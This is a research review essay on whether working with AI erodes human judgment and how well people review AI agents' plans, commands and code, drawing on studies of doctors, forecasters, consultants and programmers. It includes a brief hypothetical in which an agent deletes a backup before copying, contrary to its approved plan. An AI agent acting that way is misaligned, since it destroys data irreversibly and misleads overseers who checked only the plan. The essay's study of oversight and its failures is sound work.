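*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes these results as evidence against skill loss but notes that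 the research team included developers of the AI system.

The doctors might have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and there was no group without access to it, so a general improvement could hide a small loss. The detection rate may also be too narrow a measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that these numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for AI marks to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way.

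Patients may be better off with AI even if doctors lose some unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got AI and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at the others. That may be enough reason for a hospital to use AI, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer also has to catch what the AI misses.

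### How fast skills fade and whether they return

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that current studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The studies of pilots don't settle this either. Mengelkoch's team found substantial loss after four months without flying, but didn't measure how fast a skill fades in someone who supervises the task every day. Casner and colleagues didn't retrain their pilots and test them again, so a few hours of practice might have restored most of what they had lost. The Anthropic engineer who expected fading skills to come back when needed could be right.

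A better study would randomly assign experts to work with or without AI for several months, and test everyone without AI before the period, during it, on the first day after it and some weeks later. The later tests would show whether any drop in performance persisted, as it should if the experts had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another.

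It is also unclear how much of this applies to judging plans. A doctor can recognize a polyp on the screen without predicting what will happen ten steps later. Colonoscopy resembles oversight mainly in that a person has to keep looking for problems while a machine looks too. Navigation is a closer match, since the pilots had to know where they were in a sequence, what came next and whether the instrument readings still made sense. But they were following a published chart, and nobody asked them to judge whether another route would have been better.

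## Judging strategies, plans and forecasts with AI advice

The 747 pilots didn't have to choose their route. Other researchers have tested AI advice on tasks that mainly require good choices, such as forecasting, running a business and picking the better of two plans. These tasks resemble long-horizon judgment much more than doing fractions or finding polyps does.

AI advice can make the decision at hand better or worse. It might also change how well people later judge things without advice. These two effects can be opposite, as they were for the chess students with the help button. The claim that people lose judgment is about the later effect, but the main experiments measured only decisions people made with the AI's help. Those decisions still matter for oversight, because a reviewer always sees the agent's proposal before deciding.

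### Forecasting with an assistant

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Çelebi (2025) recounts in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that participants first looked at a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, after which everyone submitted a revised forecast.

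People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while people who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion group's turned out to be more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. (It could equally be a sign that people copied a number from the screen.)

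The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT made people optimistic than that it made them bad forecasters, because it used only one stock and the result depends heavily on what that stock happened to do. Suppose people initially forecast a price of $150, then move to $155 after using ChatGPT or $148 after a discussion. If the price ends at $145, ChatGPT made their forecasts worse and discussion improved them. If it ends at $160, the reverse is true.

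The optimism may do harm more generally. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models predict that recent trends in a share price will continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. The executives' version of ChatGPT had no current market data, so it could base its forecasts on little except the trend.

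A larger experiment found that AI made people's forecasts more accurate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts that 991 people made in November 2023 on six questions about the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month and how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on its last day. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo. One of these was told to reason like an expert forecaster, for example by starting from how often similar things had happened before, and the other was told to neglect such base rates and be overconfident. The third chatbot was a much weaker model told not to forecast.

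The table shows people's errors, which the researchers scaled so that they could average across questions. Lower numbers are better.

| Measure of error | Weak chatbot | Expert-style assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group, based on medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
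| Group, based on medians, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With either GPT-4-Turbo assistant, people's errors were about a quarter smaller than with the weak chatbot. The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, distorts the comparison between the two assistants. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, and people with the biased assistant did better on this question simply because they forecast higher numbers. Without that question, people did better with the expert-style assistant than with the biased one, although the researchers hadn't planned to leave it out.

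Surprisingly, even a deliberately biased assistant helped. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, its forecasts were all too high, by 13% to 471%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that the assistant gave people a rough idea of how big the answer was. Someone with no idea how many planes are in the air could be off by a factor of a hundred, while the biased assistant's forecast for flights was only 46% too high.

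This would also explain why the executives had the opposite experience. They had just seen Nvidia's price on a chart, so they already knew roughly how big the answer was, and ChatGPT could add only a prediction of where the price was going. An experienced programmer reading an agent's plan probably also starts with a reasonable view, which advice could improve or worsen.

The last row of the table shows that, without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant made individuals more accurate on average but made the group less accurate. Suppose three people working alone are off by −30, 0 and +30. Their average error is 20, but the middle forecast is exactly right. If a biased assistant leaves all three off by +15, each is closer on average, but the middle forecast is now off by 15. Taking the middle forecast cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. The evidence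 for this effect is shaky, because including the Bitcoin question reverses it, but the logic applies to any team whose members all consult the same AI before approving a plan, and their agreement would be weaker evidence for the plan than it seems.

Everyone in this experiment had some kind of chatbot, so the results don't rule out that people would have done better without one, though Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely. Current models forecast far better than GPT-4-Turbo did, so people using them would probably gain more. Neither experiment tested whether people became better or worse at forecasting without AI.

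### Telling good advice from bad

A forecaster can simply adopt an assistant's number, but a business owner has to decide which advice to act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 adviser as many questions as they liked over WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, explaining their benefits and how to carry them out. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed everyone about their revenue and profits four times over the next two months.

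On average, the adviser made no detectable difference (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did almost 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Those above the median did about 15% better, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The adviser's effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.013), and the difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues.

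In 2024, the researchers thought the struggling entrepreneurs did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. But the version later published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that neither the questions people asked nor the advice they received explains the difference, which seems to come from which advice they chose to implement. Columbia Business School reports that weaker performers were more likely to follow generic recommendations.

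The appendix illustrates the idea with an imaginary set of suggestions, whose effects on a business range from a 15% loss to a 15% gain. Cutting prices is near the bottom, and renting out new gaming accessories is near the top. If the set is evenly balanced, a person who picked at random would gain nothing on average. Someone who recognized the better suggestions would gain a good deal, and someone drawn to the worse ones would lose money. An adviser with no average effect could therefore be very useful to some people and harmful to others.

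The entrepreneurs got different results from similar advice, which supports the third claim in the chain, that supervising AI takes a skill people could lose. But the researchers didn't measure judgment directly. Low profits can also reflect a bad location or a lack of money, and either could keep an owner from following the better suggestions. The earlier explanation probably seemed convincing too. The experiment also couldn't have detected whether the adviser changed anyone's judgment, because the entrepreneurs could keep using it throughout.

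The Kenyan adviser gave both good and bad suggestions. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports another well-known experiment, in which researchers tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on a problem chosen because AI would get it wrong, to see whether the consultants would notice. The paper first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

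*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary by Business Data Solutions, describes a study of 758 consultants. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing a product and bringing it to market, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. A misleading business case required consultants to compare a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% and 60.0% in the two groups with GPT-4.

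Since the researchers assigned people at random, about 84.5% of the consultants in each AI group should have been able to solve the case without AI. At least 16% of those consultants in the AI group that did better, and at least 29% in the group that did worse, must therefore have got the case wrong because they had AI. The experiment was far too short for people to lose skills, so this looks like automation bias.

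The training seems to have made the consultants do worse on this case. McGlauflin (2023) reports in *Fortune* that those who did worst had received a 30-minute introduction to ChatGPT that covered its limitations. The researchers blamed overconfidence. Telling overseers about automation bias, as the EU's AI Act envisages, may not be enough to protect them from it.

Because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, the fall in correct answers doesn't show how AI affects business decisions in general. Current models would probably solve this case. The experiment still measures how often experts catch a plausible wrong answer. They won't necessarily get better at that as wrong answers become rarer, and they might get worse because they would have fewer reasons to check.

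### Choosing between two plans

A person reviewing a plan has to predict, from reading it, how well it will work. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can do this. In the study, 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions, some maths problems and some trivia, such as which country invented the sport a particular team plays. AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had written two plans for each question. The plans gave the steps in order but didn't reveal any answers.

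Each person read both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for maths, a search tool for trivia and three minutes for each question. The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one.

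A good plan could look bad if weaker solvers happened to get it. To allow for this, Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each person a skill *θ* and each combination of question and plan a difficulty *β*. The chance that the person's first answer is correct is

1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *γ* determines how sharply the chance depends on skill. With *γ* = 1, a person whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a person one unit more skilled has a 73% chance. The model handles the time people took in a similar way. Both plans for a question lead to the same answer, so if one combination is less difficult than the other, its plan must be the more helpful one.

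The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52.0% of the time for maths and 55.7% for trivia, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o did only slightly better at predicting which plan would help people more (58.7% and 56.3%).

This comparison slightly understates how well people judged the plans. There were only about seven attempts per plan, so the data must sometimes identify the wrong plan as the more helpful one. If that happened 30% of the time, people who picked the truly better plan 60% of the time would agree with the data only 54% of the time. The researchers also made a comparison that avoids this problem. The software assigned plans at random, so people sometimes got the plan they had picked and sometimes the one they had rejected. They were usually about as fast and accurate either way.

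People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. This preference made sense for trivia, where shorter plans did help more. For maths, neither length nor any other feature the researchers examined, such as readability, made a detectable difference to how well a plan worked. Together, these features explain only about an eighth of the variation in people's preferences.

The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game. One plan used season totals. It subtracted the points from free throws and two-pointers, divided the remaining 135 points by three to get the number of three-pointers, then divided that by the number of games. The other plan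 started with the average of 23 points per game and subtracted 4 and 10, leaving 9 points, or three shots. Both plans are correct. Most people preferred the one with season totals, perhaps because it was more familiar, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on the first try, compared with everyone who used the other plan.

Some of the misjudgments would have been hard to avoid. One trivia plan combined two facts in a single web search, which looked efficient, but the search tool then led one person to an irrelevant page, which nobody could have known from reading the plan. Other misjudgments were more worrying. On one maths question, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary last step about rounding.

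Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans. The plan people preferred worked better for the agent 55.3% of the time in maths and 49.0% in trivia. This is the closest result to plan review, though people were predicting which plan would help them, not an agent.

People may still be able to recognize a bad plan. The researchers' attention checks included comparisons in which one plan was clearly incorrect, and only seven participants failed the checks. Most of the other plans were sound, and when people failed with the least helpful ones, it was usually because they had carried out a correct step badly. Stopping disastrous plans matters more for oversight than ranking two decent ones, and it may be easier. But in the database job, every step of the dangerous plan looked reasonable, and a reviewer who liked short plans would have had no reason to object to it.

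The participants got faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, but they had plans to follow throughout and may have just been getting used to the software. The researchers didn't test whether the participants had become better at making their own plans or choosing between plans.

### Judgment after the advice is gone

Very few studies have measured how AI advice affects people's later judgment on tasks like these. A forecasting experiment could easily do so by bringing people back a week later and asking them more questions without a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from games. The help button slowed the chess students' learning, but feedback on planning improved people's later play in the spider game. If forecasting and strategy work the same way, the effect on later judgment will depend on whether the advice replaces people's thinking or responds to it.

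Without such tests, people often cite surveys. *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (Dunham, 2026) mentions a Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical engagement with its output. This is relevant to the first claim in the chain, that people think less while a tool is helping them, but it is weak evidence that they lose the ability to think critically.

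People who put in less effort don't necessarily lose ability. An accountant who stops checking a calculator's sums can still add. Less effort can also be the right choice if the AI is reliable on that task, and people's confidence in the AI may partly reflect that reliability. People are also poor judges of how AI affects them, as the students in the Turkish school were. A survey that questions people only once can't show a decline, because it has no earlier answers to compare.

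A theory published in the *Academy of Management Review* proposes how managers might lose judgment when they use AI. According to the University of Bath, Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues focus on "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. They argue that managers under intense time pressure will use AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions, seeking other views and learning from what happens. They call the result "epistemic de-skilling". The same tools could have the opposite effect when managers know they will have to justify their decisions, because they would have to fill the gaps in the AI's explanations themselves.

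This is a plausible model of what could happen, but it doesn't measure actual outcomes. Its account of de-skilling is close to what Bainbridge wrote about newcomers who only watch. The optimistic half depends on managers noticing gaps in an explanation, and they may not. Çelebi reports that many of the executives forecasting Nvidia's price were impressed by how detailed and confident ChatGPT's answers were, and gave those answers more weight than their own judgment.

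Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant whom Dunham interviewed, points out that time pressure and accountability are separate conditions that can occur together. Someone who must approve an agent's plan before a deadline, and will take the blame if it goes wrong, faces both. To find out which matters more, researchers could randomly vary how much time managers have and whether they must defend their decisions, let them work with AI for some months, and then give them new problems to solve without it.

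## How people review agents' actions and plans

The argument's last claim is that people with weaker judgment approve more bad plans and stop fewer agents that have gone off course. Software work is the best place to test this, because many programmers now supervise AI agents every day. Nobody has tested it directly by following programmers through years of accepting suggestions and then measuring how well they review an agent's work. But researchers have measured how often people catch agents' mistakes, and some of their results help explain why people miss so many.

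### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Code showing that people approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. These rates don't measure how well people review. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts, so a 97% approval rate could come from either careful or careless reviewing. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler design, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for changes before the work starts.

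Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either worked that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command. These users decided in advance about a whole class of actions, which takes more foresight than approving a single command.

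To test how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

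Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. Programmers would probably read more carefully if their own files were at stake, although people also tend to be careful when they know they are being watched.

The drop from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

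If the drop is real, it is almost certainly habituation, but habituation during the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command when it came early. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, not cared what happened in a test environment, or not understood the command. Showing the command again to everyone who had approved it, and asking what it would do, would have helped to separate testers who had not been paying attention from those who lacked the knowledge to review the command at all, since only the first group could have explained the danger.

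### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Reviewers also seem to approve more of agents' work over longer periods. On most software projects, a programmer or agent submits a change as a pull request, which someone reviews before it becomes part of the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects between January and July 2025. The study split each person's reviews, 11,429 in total, into an earlier and a later half.

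Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. About half of them became more approving, while 28% became less so. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical time between an agent submitting a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Pull requests probably waited longer in a queue, since people are unlikely to have spent three times as long reading while writing less.

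Better agents could produce the same rise in approvals. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound pull requests and 10% of faulty ones. If 29% of an agent's pull requests are sound, the reviewer will approve about 30% overall. If the agent improves until 38% are sound, and the reviewer's standards stay the same, the overall rate will rise to about 37%. But it will also rise to about 37% if the agent doesn't improve and the reviewer starts to approve 19% of faulty pull requests. A rise in the approval rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the agent improved or the reviewer let through nearly twice as many faulty pull requests. The agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

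Yu and colleagues still favour habituation, mainly because people who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents with good reason would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. This isn't very convincing, because reviewers often comment to point out faults, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will comment less, however closely they read.

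A better argument is that approval depended more on how many agent pull requests a person had already reviewed than on the date. If approvals rose only because agents improved, the date should matter more. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also learn to give agents better instructions, in which case experience would lead to better code as well as more approvals.

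The researchers also looked at pull requests written by people on the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of the agents' pull requests. By June, they approved only 29.1% of the human pull requests, about ten points below the rate for agents. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have grown used to agents' code, or the agents may have improved. Approval of human code might have fallen because agents had taken over the easy changes and left people with the difficult ones.

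*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) is a follow-up that analyzed the same 11,429 reviews by the same 400 people, and two of its three authors had worked on the earlier paper. It reports that the rise in approvals "replicates", but a second analysis of the same data was almost bound to find the same rise, so it doesn't count as a replication. The rise is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

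The follow-up is more useful for its data on comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth of people's reviews to 17.5 in the last, and comments stayed about as varied, technical and constructive as before. If reviewers were getting careless, their comments might have become shorter or vaguer. Yu and colleagues also say approval of human code showed no clear trend over the same months, which makes the earlier comparison with agents look less solid. They suggest that defect rates after the code is merged would be the cleanest test. If reviewers had become careless, more faults per approved pull request should have reached users.

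### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched agents run, which the researchers think was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. That reason may apply less now that agents do longer tasks.

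Reviewing everything took too long, so the developers used shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as proof of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to check it.

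Checking only the plan would be especially dangerous in the database job. Suppose the programmer approves a plan to copy the data, check it and then delete the old backup, but the agent runs short of disk space and deletes the backup first. If the programmer later checks only the plan, the job will look safe, even to someone with good judgment about plans, because the plan was good.

When people trust an agent in an unfamiliar area, the problem is closer to a lack of ability than a lack of attention. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but by their own account they were no judge of Go. Another compared the answers of two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

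The developers didn't take these shortcuts everywhere. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would rely on that developer to explain it in meetings. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right for prototypes, where a mistake does little harm, but it is harder to accept for production code that nobody on the team understands.

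Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers each use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The researchers turned the diagrams into a framework with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, giving the agent corrections, fixing things by hand, and updating the standing instructions that agents read. They based it on an older framework of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which had no separate stage for waiting. While waiting, one developer sometimes watched YouTube, and some planned work for another agent.

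One of these developers gave a good reason not to treat a plan as proof that the result will be right. A plan can't capture everything the person wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and the person can see those guesses only by reviewing the result.

Park and colleagues also analyzed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Developers described putting a lot of effort into planning so that they could leave an agent alone for longer. They told the agent what not to change, had it ask them about missing details, or had one agent criticize another's plan. Some still wrote the most difficult code themselves so that they would keep understanding the system. These developers got plenty of practice at planning, which counts against the worry that working with AI leaves people with none. But the researchers chose the threads with the most material about supervision, so the developers in them were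 probably unusually conscientious.

A much larger dataset also suggests that people keep most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI models to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This offers some reassurance about the first claim in the chain, at least for people who direct agents. However, choosing a goal or approach counts as a planning decision even if the person never considers what could go wrong later.

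In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who had used coding agents. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code they were working on, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting past review. The two problems are connected, since bugs are easier to miss in unfamiliar code.

### Trusting a plausible plan

An experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, suggests that people are not good at reviewing plans, despite the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan for each task, and three of the six plans were flawed. The researchers asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

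The table covers the 127 participants, about half of the total, who could not edit the plans. They were in two groups, and the range shows the share of each group that distrusted the plan. The last column shows how often the agent got the task right when nobody could intervene at any stage.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Correct result without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
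| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 3–6% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | Correct | 13–16% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

People could not tell the flawed plans from the correct ones. On average, they distrusted each kind 13% of the time. He et al. think the plans were too plausible because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required.

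The last column makes this result somewhat less worrying. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed by the researchers' standards, but the agent usually got the right result, so people who trusted the plan were mostly right about the outcome. The currency plan, however, put both exchanges in a single step, and this agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Anyone reading the plan as an ordinary to-do list would have seen both exchanges there. The researchers had explained the one-action limit in a tutorial, but people still had to remember it and work out what the agent would do with the plan. Reviewing a plan therefore requires knowing how the agent works as well as understanding the task.

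For the trip to Japan, the plan had nothing wrong with it, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. Nobody could have seen this by reading the plan. When people could correct the agent during the work, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, so most of them still didn't catch the mistake.

Letting people edit plans didn't make them better at judging which plans to trust, and the effect on plan quality was mixed. On a five-point scale, the currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.3, while the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who can't tell good plans from bad ones are about as likely to damage a good plan as to repair a bad one. The participants were online workers with only a few pence at stake for each good plan, and the plans came from GPT-3.5. Current agents make far better plans, but the mistakes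 they do make may be just as plausible.

People also trust a wrong result if the process seems sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In one task, people used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though people could edit the plan, watch the browser and read a log of every action.

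In a later study, people judged whether finished answers were right. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process was "reasonable". They found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the process, probably because an outline can be sensible even when the agent has carried out one of the steps badly. An overview may help people find their place after an interruption, but it can also leave out the detail they need to spot a mistake.

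Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't noticeably more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Still, a team that judged the display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have overestimated how much it helped.

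### Where reviews go wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why people miss mistakes. The researchers had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality.

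In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example that came with the task might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

People found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The researchers traced what people had done in each case. These are the 43 failures:

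| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The person tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The person recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the automatic checks, so they would have looked diligent in an activity log. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. Some asked the agent to check its own code, relying on the judgment of the system they were supposed to review.

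A person might make only general checks because they aren't trying hard or because they don't know what else to test. One result suggests that effort and expectations matter a great deal. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how their code had done in a fuller test. In the next three tasks, they fixed 51% of hidden defects, compared with 28% before. Nobody's programming ability doubles within one session. They checked about as often as before, but recognized the defect much more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. (They may also have learned what sort of defect to look for, which is a small gain in ability.)

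Any extra vigilance after seeing an agent fail may wear off quickly. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in one of 11 when they did a problem-free task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

People who rated themselves as more skilled in Python also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall relationship was statistically significant (correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). One participant said they understood what the code should produce but not how all of it worked, so they accepted it and ran the tests. More attention alone might not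 have helped this person much.

Attention and ability both limit how well people review, and even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects. The programmers Anthropic tested probably failed largely because they weren't paying attention, since the command was clearly dangerous. Finding a hidden defect requires both paying attention and knowing what to look for. A long plan with one badly placed step is much more like a hidden defect than a clearly dangerous command.

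### Judging a plan one could not make

Experience with agents, unlike programming ability, may not help people catch mistakes. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents found no more defects than people who rarely did. He and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI language models trusted the agent more in general but were no better at judging which plans to trust. Delegating to agents doesn't seem to give people the practice they need to oversee them, perhaps because people seldom find out what they missed.

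Knowledge of the task seems to matter much more. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had an AI model rate each user's expertise in the task. Novices achieved what the company calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions where something went wrong, the success rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. In these sessions, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of other users. The comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions.

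The largest improvement came between novice and intermediate. If the same is true of oversight, an expert who has lost some skill might still supervise an agent nearly as well as before, but a beginner who never reaches an intermediate level would do much worse. Missed learning would then be a more serious problem than skill loss.

Experts may have done better partly because good supervision was part of the definition of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Verified success also doesn't guarantee correct work. It requires a sign such as passing tests, saved changes or a satisfied user, and all the hidden defects in the experiment with 36 people passed their tests. A person who unknowingly approved faulty code could easily count as a success.

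Job titles made less difference. People in software occupations had verified success in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. Some people can judge a program they could not have written. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules an account reconciliation script must follow, and catches a case it handles wrongly at the end of the month.

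The same is true of some plans. In the database job, a manager who has never copied a database can still object to deleting the old backup first if they know that copying sometimes fails. The manager needs to know what the work must preserve and how it might go wrong, but not how to write the commands. A programmer who knows every command from memory might miss the problem if they never ask what happens when copying fails.

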